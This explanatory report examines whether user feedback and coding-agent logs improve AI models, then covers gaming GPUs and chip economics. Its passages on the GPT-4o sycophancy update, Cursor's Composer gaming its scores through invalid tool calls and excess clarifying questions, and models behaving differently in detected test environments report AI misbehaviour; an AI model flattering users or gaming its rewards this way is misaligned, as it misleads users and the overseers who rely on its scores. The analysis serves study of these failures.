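| None beyond the original model | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model that knows the user's preferences | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Information about the users raised the simulated user's ratings by 3 to 6 points but raised scores on the general tests by about a point or less. Nearly all of the improvement on the general tests came from training on people's requests without using their reactions.

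The same researchers report that average scores on hard problems rose from 26.5% to 31.8% across four tests of maths, science and general reasoning. But they found no public dataset of real users discussing such problems, so they simulated the users. The simulated users relied on labels from human annotators to point out the faulty step in a solution. This is good evidence that pointing out errors helps a model reason, but few real users could find a mistake in an olympiad proof.

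Training on real conversations has had small and mixed effects on hard tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained two models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. On a set of difficult prompts, mostly maths and coding, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.0 to 15.5, but the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model also got slightly worse, falling from 14.0 to 13.4. Both models got better at following instructions in every case.

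Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using user complaints to improve training data can lower a model's scores on hard questions. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it lowered that model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

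Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, or praised it to coax it into going further. Training on that praise would reward the model for complying with such requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier studies underrated feedback because the models used to judge the answers could not recognise the improvement. They asked two models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time if the stronger model had written it and 54% if the weaker had.

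That could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, in which feedback helped on one test and hurt on the other. They used the same judge for both tests, so a uniform bias would not produce this difference. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models judge less accurately on problems they cannot fix themselves, which would affect a harder test more.

The study's measure of success, however, favours revisions written with the user's comment in view, because it counted a problem as fixed if a judge model rated the revision as having addressed that comment. On the real conversations, this judge agreed with human checkers only a little more than chance. The study also tested revisions within a conversation and did not train a model on them, so it shows that comments contain useful information but not that a model would retain it through training.

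None of these experiments used a frontier model. Much of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' study came from copying a stronger model's answers, which the laboratory with the best model cannot do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented use of ratings in training went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

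The update combined several changes, including new ways of using fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, and the company believes the changes together weakened it. Because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company does not say how much the ratings or any other change contributed.

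Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

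By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The live comparison was a poor check on training that rewarded approval, because both relied on whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to get more thumbs-up without being more useful would pass. The 0.95 correlation in Meta's study has the same limitation. It shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but the version that kept saying goodbye also received hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining their score with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

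Wide deployment also exposed the fault within two days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it, and the company improved its testing process as a result. But the model itself went back to its earlier version. The episode is stronger evidence about behaviour than about capability, because OpenAI did not report that the update had made GPT-4o worse at hard tasks.

### How much more conversations add

In a model published in 2023, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright analyse competition between firms whose products improve with customers' data, a process they call data-enabled learning. Data from one customer can improve the product for everybody (across-user learning) or only for that customer (within-user learning), as when a chatbot stores someone's preferred report format. How long a firm's lead lasts depends partly on the shape of its learning curve. A firm with many customers can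 stay ahead if more data keeps improving the product, but if the curve soon flattens, a rival can catch up with much less data.

Only across-user learning directly makes a model more capable for everyone. Within-user learning mostly helps keep customers, whose spending can still fund research. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that 47.9% of the complaints and corrections they extracted would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest reflect what one person wanted, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

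The gains from training a model on one user's replies can level off quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, up from 50% before training. The next 150 exchanges raised the figure above 95%, leaving little room for further improvement with this user.

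In learning across users, the variety of users matters as well as the volume of data. When Jin and colleagues trained on equal amounts of data from 1,268 users and from 10, the larger group gave better results. Filtering the data for quality matters even more. Training on rewritten answers raised their user-based scores by 23.4 points with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 points without one. Some of that difference may come from the reward models used as the filter, because their scores added information that did not come from users. Training on old conversations can also make a model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the logged answers, some of which came from GPT-3.5, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

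Very large numbers of users are most clearly useful for measuring small differences between models. In a live test with N prompts for each version, the uncertainty in the difference between their rates of hearts is approximately:

standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

With a usual rate p of 0.1% and a million prompts per version, the standard error is about 4.5% of that rate, so the true gain behind the 9.7% measured in Meta's test could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. Distinguishing a 1% gain from chance would take about 77 million prompts per version. The number needed is probably higher, since the formula treats every prompt as independent and the same person may send many.

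Unlike a small rival, a company with hundreds of millions of users can routinely run such tests of what users like. But each halving of the uncertainty takes four times as many prompts, and the added precision is only about users' preferences. A laboratory doesn't need users to measure progress on maths or coding, because it can use problems with known answers.

### Paying experts instead

A laboratory can also hire people to write tasks, answers and grading criteria. AI developers were already spending heavily on this work by 2025. Surge AI, which supplies it, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of a competitor, Scale AI, though the deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5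 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

When paid workers can produce the same data as users, the user data is worth no more to a laboratory than the cost of hiring those workers. For ordinary ratings, that cost is low. If an annotator earning $40 an hour needs three minutes to compare two answers, 100,000 comparisons would cost $200,000, a negligible expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research compute.

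Experts are most useful where ordinary feedback is weakest. A mathematician can write a problem just beyond a model's ability and supply a verified answer that can be used to score any number of rollouts. Meta's training of its AI characters also suggests that paid judgements can be more valuable than free ones. Meta had millions of real conversations to learn from, but it still took its main reward from annotators because it could control the quality of their work.

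Simulated users are cheaper still. *UserRL (2025)* trained models to work with people by having other models play the users, and found that the skills carried over to real users in some tests. But a simulation can only make the kinds of requests that its designers or its model can produce, and real users bring problems outside that range.

Buying that breadth would be harder than buying ratings, but few companies would serve people just to obtain it. OpenAI spent an estimated $4 billion on serving free users in 2025. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 40 million hours of expert work, or about 20,000 people working full time for a year. OpenAI has other reasons to serve free users, so collecting their conversations costs little extra. If OpenAI ended the free service, though, a fraction of the savings could pay for a great deal of targeted training data.

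## Coding assistants and other agent products as training data

Paid experts are useful to a laboratory partly because they can supply a task together with a way to check the answer. Some customers provide both in the course of their own work, mostly when they use agents, which are products in which a model works through a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. When a programmer asks an agent to repair a login page, the request and the surrounding code make up a realistic task. The agent probably did well if the tests pass and the programmer keeps the change, and probably did badly if the programmer reverts it an hour later.

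These outcomes are more informative than a thumbs-up, which shows only that someone liked an answer. They are still imperfect, because programmers sometimes keep bad code when they are in a hurry or delete good code when their plans change. Anysphere, the company that makes the AI code editor Cursor, has described how it trained two models on such signals.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

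Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified example of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

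0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual scoring also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

The training method assumes that the suggestions came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to send the new version to users and collect fresh decisions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours.

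The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted a quarter of suggestions before, the number of unwanted ones fell by about 28%. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the model could write code it couldn't write before.

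### Retraining an agent every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's agent model, which carries out whole tasks. The editor records how people respond to the agent's work. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into scores and uses them to adjust all the model's parameters. Before releasing the new version, Cursor checks that it doesn't perform significantly worse on a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

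In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the gains in quality were small. The agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response fell more, by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or the number of users, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

Live training also saves a modest amount of money on generating rollouts, because the model has already produced them for customers. Suppose each update used 5 billion tokens, all written by Composer, and Composer used 23.4 billion parameters per token, as Beam does. Generating those tokens separately at 5% utilisation would take about 1,300 chip-hours, or $2,600 at $2 per chip-hour. With an update every five hours, the saving would be less than $5 million a year, or about $23 million at 1% utilisation. If live use is worth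 much more than this to a laboratory, the value must come from the tasks and the scores.

The scores are noisy, however, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. The noise probably arises partly because a user's task usually gets a single attempt, with no other rollouts to compare it with. A failure could be due to a hard task or a vague request just as easily as a mistake by the model.

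### How Composer exploited its scores

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had originally discarded examples containing invalid calls, so Composer received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its score depended on the edits it made. This was harder to spot because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Nothing in the scoring discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the scoring.

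Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users need the work done. They write that if the score really captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet. Many of the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before release liked it, and a programmer might not object to one extra question. Cursor's engineers had to be watching the right statistic to notice the problem with clarifying questions.

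### SpaceX's purchase and the dispute with OpenAI

SpaceXAI had plenty of chips but few business customers. In April 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, took an option to buy Cursor and agreed to supply it with computing capacity. SpaceX wrote in its share prospectus that AI-assisted coding generates "context-rich, verifiable data", including programmers' prompts, repeated attempts and software design decisions. It expected access to this data to improve its model training, including for Grok.

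SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model with Cursor for several months (Fortune, 2026). The companies released it in July as Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" recording how people worked with code and software tools. This is direct evidence that a product's usage records went into a large general-purpose model, but Cursor published no comparison with a version trained without them, so it is unclear how much they helped.

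SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August for $60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That is nearly five times what SpaceX's AI division spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, although SpaceX agreed to pay in shares. The price also covered a popular product, its revenue and its engineers, so it does not show how much the data was worth. When Cursor (2026) announced that the sale had closed, it emphasised access to chips and cheaper models and did not mention data.

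Two weeks later, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It did not mention Cursor's records of its users.

OpenAI did not carry out the plan. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The protections for outputs may mean OpenAI was worried about SpaceX training on them, but the companies have disclosed few details.

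Commentators have claimed more than the companies have. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, treated the April deal as an admission that Musk's laboratory was behind, and expected the laboratory to use Cursor's data to strengthen Grok. SpaceX's prospectus supports the expectation about data. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays less well-supported theories from TechCrunch about why OpenAI changed its mind, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its share offering and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

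### Turning failures into tasks and tests

A company can learn from its customers without training on their sessions. If users keep reporting the same failure, researchers can write tasks that exercise the missing skill and tests that detect the failure.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, says it trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant, Copilot. These models suggest a programmer's next edit, and some of the changes to them are meant to address specific complaints from developers. Each candidate goes through targeted test cases and then daily use by engineers at GitHub and Microsoft. The most promising ones then handle a small share of real requests, while GitHub measures how often people accept or hide the suggestions.

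Cursor had a comparable experience with an early version of Composer, according to notes on a conference talk published by AI Engineer. Users praised its speed but did not find it capable enough for everyday work. In response, the company built an internal benchmark from its own code and development work, and aimed for a model that its own programmers would choose to use every day. Running several tools at once and searching code by meaning both helped.

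In this case, customers revealed the problem and employees provided the material for the test. Even without customers, a large laboratory would have thousands of engineers using its agents, and they would find many of the same faults. They would be less likely to find faults that arise only in old banking software or in a language that none of them uses. Deployment helps here by exposing a wider range of failures, but no laboratory has published an estimate of what that is worth.

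### What live work leaves out

People tend to give an agent jobs they expect it to manage. Such jobs help make a model more reliable, but they teach it less as it improves. Cursor had this problem when developing Grok 4.5 and had to design many problems to be too hard even for frontier models. Live sessions also include some hard tasks, and when an agent fails at one, the programmer may finish it by hand. A model that trains on the whole session can then learn from a solution it could not have produced. Such sessions may be one of the more valuable parts of Cursor's data, although neither company has said so.

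The most meaningful outcomes also take the longest to arrive. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. With an update every five hours, an outcome that takes a day to appear comes from a model about five updates old. That is only slightly longer than the delays that proved harmless in INTELLECT-2's tests, but a month's delay would amount to well over a hundred updates. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer without supervision, which would make feedback rarer. They also expect it to be clearer, because users would judge finished work.

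Many customers forbid any training on their data. Cursor's Privacy Mode prevents the company from training on a customer's data, according to the policy text ConductAtlas recorded. More than half of Cursor's users had turned it on, according to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. The share of code it protects could be even larger if big companies, which write a lot of code, are more likely to use it.

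An entry in Slack's app directory said that Cursor might use data from customers with Privacy Mode off to improve its product "but never for third-party training". SpaceX did not yet own Cursor when the two companies trained Grok 4.5. This does not establish that anyone broke the promise, since the entry is undated and Cursor helped develop the model. Cursor has described the data only in broad terms, and the blogger onyxdigital asked in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving* whether it included material from business customers.

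A laboratory can also lose data it has already collected. In July 2026, a security researcher found that an earlier SpaceXAI coding tool, also called Grok Build, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then.

Other kinds of office work lack some of the advantages of code. A test suite can check code in minutes, but there is no equivalent test for whether a legal memo is sound. Agents for such work will produce plenty of realistic tasks, but the scores for those tasks will often be closer to those from chat than to those from code.

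### Building the tasks instead

The main alternative is a constructed environment, an artificial workspace containing a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to check the result. Developers can make these tasks as hard as they like, run each one many times and get a score immediately. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run used such tasks.

Cursor has far more live data than most companies but still relies heavily on synthetic tasks. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. To make one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a program that has extensive tests, while keeping the rest of the program working. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the tests provide the score. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own test, just behind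 Claude Opus 4.7's 64.8%. The result shows what a specialised model can achieve when its training includes many synthetic tasks, but it does not separate their effect from that of other training.

Hard environments used to require a lot of labour. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If that meant 200 engineers for three months, one environment would have taken 50 engineer-years, or $15 million at $300,000 per engineer per year. Cursor does not say what the agents' computing cost, and its claim concerns only the most demanding cases. Still, if agents can do most of this work, better models make constructed tasks cheaper, and laboratories depend less on customers for tasks.

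Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in an artificial environment, and then tries tricks to raise its score that it does not use with real customers. Live use avoids this problem, and Cursor tries to reduce it in artificial environments by copying a user's computer as closely as possible. Jackson and colleagues consider the person directing the agent the hardest part of the setting to simulate, and they developed live training largely to avoid simulating that person.

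## Video games and the origins of deep-learning hardware

Deployment could help the whole field if it pays for hardware that researchers also use, because anyone with enough money can buy a better chip, whereas only some companies can get records of live use. Video games helped in this way in the 2000s, when people who bought graphics cards to play them paid for much of the development of the chips that made deep learning practical.

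### Why a graphics card suits a neural network

A game draws a scene by applying the same short calculations to many points. To turn the camera, for example, the graphics card multiplies the coordinates of every corner of every object by the same matrix, a small table of numbers. It then calculates a colour for each pixel. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 60 frames per second, that means at least 124 million colours a second. One pixel's colour rarely depends on its neighbour's, so the card can work on thousands of pixels at once.

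Running a neural network also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. A layer of 11,008 neurons with 4,096 inputs each needs about 45 million multiplications for a single example, and they can all be done at the same time.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores and devotes much of its area to storing recent data and managing complicated sequences of instructions. A graphics processor, or GPU, uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280 gaming card as having 240 simple cores.

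### From game graphics to AlexNet

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive recounts how gaming chips became general-purpose computers. Nvidia first let game developers write small programs, called shaders, to control how the chip coloured pixels. It then gave shaders 32-bit arithmetic that followed the same standard as CPUs, which attracted scientists who wanted to run their own calculations on graphics cards. Next, it introduced Cg, a version of the C programming language for graphics, and eventually CUDA.

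CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2006, lets programmers use a GPU for general calculations without writing them as graphics operations. Nvidia released the first public version of CUDA's programming tools in the year to January 2008, according to its *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008). A few researchers had already used GPUs for neural networks without CUDA. Hooker (2020) cites examples from 2004 and 2006 in *The Hardware Lottery*.

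At Stanford, Andrew Ng's students told him about CUDA, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, built a GPU server in his dorm room. Ng says in Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia* (2023) that his group used the server for its first deep-learning experiments. Raina and colleagues, including Ng, then compared a GTX 280 GPU with a dual-core CPU on an early type of neural network. The times below are for processing a million training examples.

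| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Larger networks gained more because their bigger matrices kept more of the card's cores busy. When two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices were multiplied, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and copying data to and from the card took the rest. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the network's parameters on the card and sent training examples to it in large batches. Training time for a network with about 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to around a day.

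In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, beating software that vision experts had written by hand (Singh, *Game-Changer*, 2024). AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each when new.

### What graphics customers paid for

The $1,000 for AlexNet's cards covered a tiny part of what it had cost to develop such chips. Nvidia spent $691.6 million on research and development in the year to January 2008, up from $357.1 million two years earlier. Excluding shares and options for staff, the increase was still 75%. Research and development took about 17% of the company's $4.10 billion revenue that year and employed nearly two-thirds of its 4,985 staff.

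AI customers contributed almost nothing to this. Mark Stevens, a longtime Nvidia director, told Sequoia Capital that AI chips were a "zero billion dollar market" even between 2012 and 2015. Huang recalls that Nvidia was meanwhile selling "millions and millions" of GeForce chips a year. By the end of 2007, it had 64% of the market for separate desktop graphics chips and 75% for notebook ones.

Gamers did not fund Nvidia's whole research budget. People also bought GeForce cards to edit photos and watch films, and Nvidia did not report gaming as a separate business in 2008. Some of its research also went into chips for phones and motherboards that did little for AI. Still, ordinary computer users, many of them gamers, kept the company going until AI customers arrived. In the year before AlexNet, Nvidia's revenue was $4.0 billion, slightly below its level four years earlier, and its gross margin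 had reached 51.4%.

### The price of CUDA

Huang believed that programmers would adopt CUDA only if many people already owned a chip that could run it. Nvidia therefore put CUDA on its GeForce chips, whether or not the buyer had any use for it. Many scientists played games or built their own computers and discovered CUDA on cards they already had.

Huang says that adding CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%. A chip that sold for $100 would have cost $65 to make before CUDA and $97.50 afterwards, leaving a gross profit of $2.50. Gamers would not pay extra for a feature they did not need, so Nvidia had to accept lower profits. Huang says that its market value fell to about $1.5 billion and that the decision took a decade to pay off.

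Nvidia's accounts from the time do not fit these numbers well. Its gross margin rose from 42.4% to a record 45.6% in the year it publicly released CUDA. If CUDA had raised costs by half across the company, the margin without it would have been about 64%, which is hard to believe. The 50% figure may apply only to particular chips, and the 35% figure may come from the lower-margin years that followed.

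Nvidia's fall in value had other causes. In mid-2008 the company took a $196 million charge for faulty notebook chips, according to a statement reposted by TechPowerUp. The economy was also weak, and Huang called that financial year "extremely difficult" in TweakTown's *NVIDIA reports Q4 fiscal'09 financial results*. Nvidia lost $68 million the following financial year. CUDA was probably expensive, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in value.

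Huang's story is more convincing about who paid. Customers paid for the parts of the chip that improved graphics, while Nvidia's shareholders paid for the extra circuitry that scientists needed. Gaming demand alone might therefore have produced very fast graphics chips that were still awkward to use for research.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that hardware helps determine which research ideas succeed. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

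Neural networks are her main example. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce a network's errors. But the field did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades after the first versions of these methods appeared. CPUs were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, because data had to pass through a single narrow channel to memory. Until the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked on systems of hand-written logical rules, which suited both CPUs and the popular programming languages.

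Some engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s. Hooker blames their failure on the high cost of custom chips and the lack of a consumer market to pay for repeated improvements. The makers of the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, went bankrupt after their initial funding from DARPA, the American military research agency, ran out. The designers already knew that neural networks needed parallel hardware, so these examples support the idea that gaming mattered because it supplied customers.

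Earlier researchers lacked data as well as hardware. Ng says GPUs became useful for neural networks partly because researchers now had enough data to need them. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled images, and a researcher in 1989 would have struggled to find a comparable dataset. A faster chip would have helped earlier researchers, but probably not enough to bring AlexNet forward by two decades.

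Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. This shows that popular hardware can make an unusual idea slow to test, but not that capsule networks would have outperformed other designs on chips built for them.

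### Deep learning without games

At about the same time as AlexNet, Google trained a very large neural network without GPUs, using 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, then trained networks of similar size, with over a billion parameters, in a couple of days on three machines with four GTX 680 gaming cards each. Even if each of these machines cost three times as much as one of Google's, the hardware cost about 1/110 as much in total.

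The cards probably account for only part of that saving. In the largest test by Raina and colleagues, one gaming card did the work of about 130 CPU cores. At that rate, twelve cards would replace about 1,600 cores, a tenth of Google's total. Coates and colleagues used a newer, faster card, the GTX 680, but they also used very fast connections between machines and carefully tuned software. A better-designed CPU cluster might have matched Google's result with a few hundred machines.

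That would have been affordable for a large company but not for most university groups. If AlexNet had gained as much from GPUs as the networks in the 2009 tests, training it on one dual-core CPU would have taken between five months and two years. Students could have waited for CPUs to improve. Huang told Sequoia Capital that computers had become about ten times faster every five years. At that pace, CPUs would have taken between five and a half and nine years to make up the difference, so AlexNet would have become affordable between 2017 and 2021. The wait could have been longer, because CPU cores were already improving more slowly by 2009, or shorter if researchers had split the work among many machines.

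Without gaming chips, deep learning might have used other parallel hardware. Vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, existed long before gaming cards. But according to Hooker, specialised research computers rarely lasted commercially, partly because the next generation of ordinary processors could soon overtake them. Even without gamers, engineers and film studios would have bought some graphics chips, though in much smaller numbers and probably at higher prices. Larrabee, a many-core chip planned by Intel, might have competed in gaming graphics, so it also depended partly on that market.

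A company could also have designed a chip for neural networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Google could have afforded this, and its experiment with 1,000 machines shows it was already willing to spend heavily on neural networks. A small laboratory with no results yet would have found the cost much harder to justify.

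Without video games, deep learning would probably have started in a few rich companies in the early 2010s and reached most universities several years later. The delay at the frontier might have been only a few years. But AlexNet and much of the early work on GPUs came from universities, so the loss could have been larger than we would estimate from Google's spending power.

### What gaming's role suggests about AI serving

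Gaming still provided half of Nvidia's revenue in the 2020 financial year, according to Sherwood News' *Gaming was once Nvidia's golden goose*. By the 2025 financial year its gaming revenue was $11.4 billion, less than a tenth of the total. Fortune reported that data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2026, leaving $7.2 billion for everything else, including gaming. Gaming cards need factory capacity and memory that could be used for accelerators, so gamers now compete with AI companies for supply.

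People who pay to use AI models now support chip development much as gamers once did. Gaming's history makes it plausible that AI customers' spending will lead to better research hardware, even if they have no interest in research, but the effect may not be as large. In 2009, AI researchers had almost no money for chip development, so they could have funded almost none of what gamers paid for. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use would cost about $11.9 billion a year, slightly more than all of Nvidia's gaming revenue in its 2025 financial year. Only part of that money reaches chip designers, but research spending could now fund a lot of chip development by itself, if investors would still fund the research without customers.

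Researchers also benefited from gaming hardware at little expense. Ng's students could buy a graphics card without outbidding a company that needed thousands to serve its users, whereas AI research and deployment now compete for the same chips.

Serving has an advantage over gaming because its customers use the same kinds of models that researchers want to improve, whereas gamers just happened to need similar arithmetic. However, this closer match could discourage chip designers from supporting new methods. Hooker writes that hardware makes economic sense only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers prefer established methods with known commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage.

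*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by helping to create a market for new kinds of chip by writing software for them before they are widely available. Large laboratories have far more buying power to influence hardware than university groups had in 2009. But they also need chips that serve their current customers cheaply, and nearly all of those customers use transformers. An idea that needed very different hardware could still wait a long time for it, as neural networks did when most computer buyers wanted CPUs.

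## Volume production and the cost of accelerators and memory

Companies that buy accelerators to serve customers may also make the chips cheaper for researchers, much as gamers once helped pay for graphics chips. Higher sales spread the cost of designing a chip over more units and give manufacturers more practice making it. They also bring in money that suppliers can spend on developing better chips.

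### Sharing the cost of a design

If a company spends F on designing a chip and c on making each one, the average cost of Q chips is:

average cost = F ÷ Q + c

Suppose a company spends $80 million designing a chip, the top of Hooker's range for a typical new chip. The design adds $8,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10,000, but only $80 if it sells a million. For comparison, Nvidia's B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

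A leading accelerator probably costs far more than $80 million to design, but it sells in very large quantities. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that buyers spent about $130 billion in 2025 on the GB200 and GB300, two products from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If Nvidia spent $5 billion developing them, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 4% of the year's sales. If it had sold a third as many chips, it would have had to charge about 8% more for each one to recover the same sum. Spreading design costs across more buyers therefore matters less for the accelerators that most laboratories use than for a chip with few buyers, such as one built for an unusual kind of model.

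Factories are a fixed cost too. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász et al., 2026) puts the cost of building one at about $2 billion, which is probably low for the most advanced factories. But most chip companies send their designs to foundries, which pool orders from many customers. A factory can therefore make accelerators alongside phone and computer chips, whose buyers would still pay for much of the equipment if nobody served AI models.

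### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time a factory doubles the total number it has ever made. Economists have since applied his rule to many other products. Wright's law is usually written as:

c(Q) = c0 × (Q ÷ Q0)^(−b)

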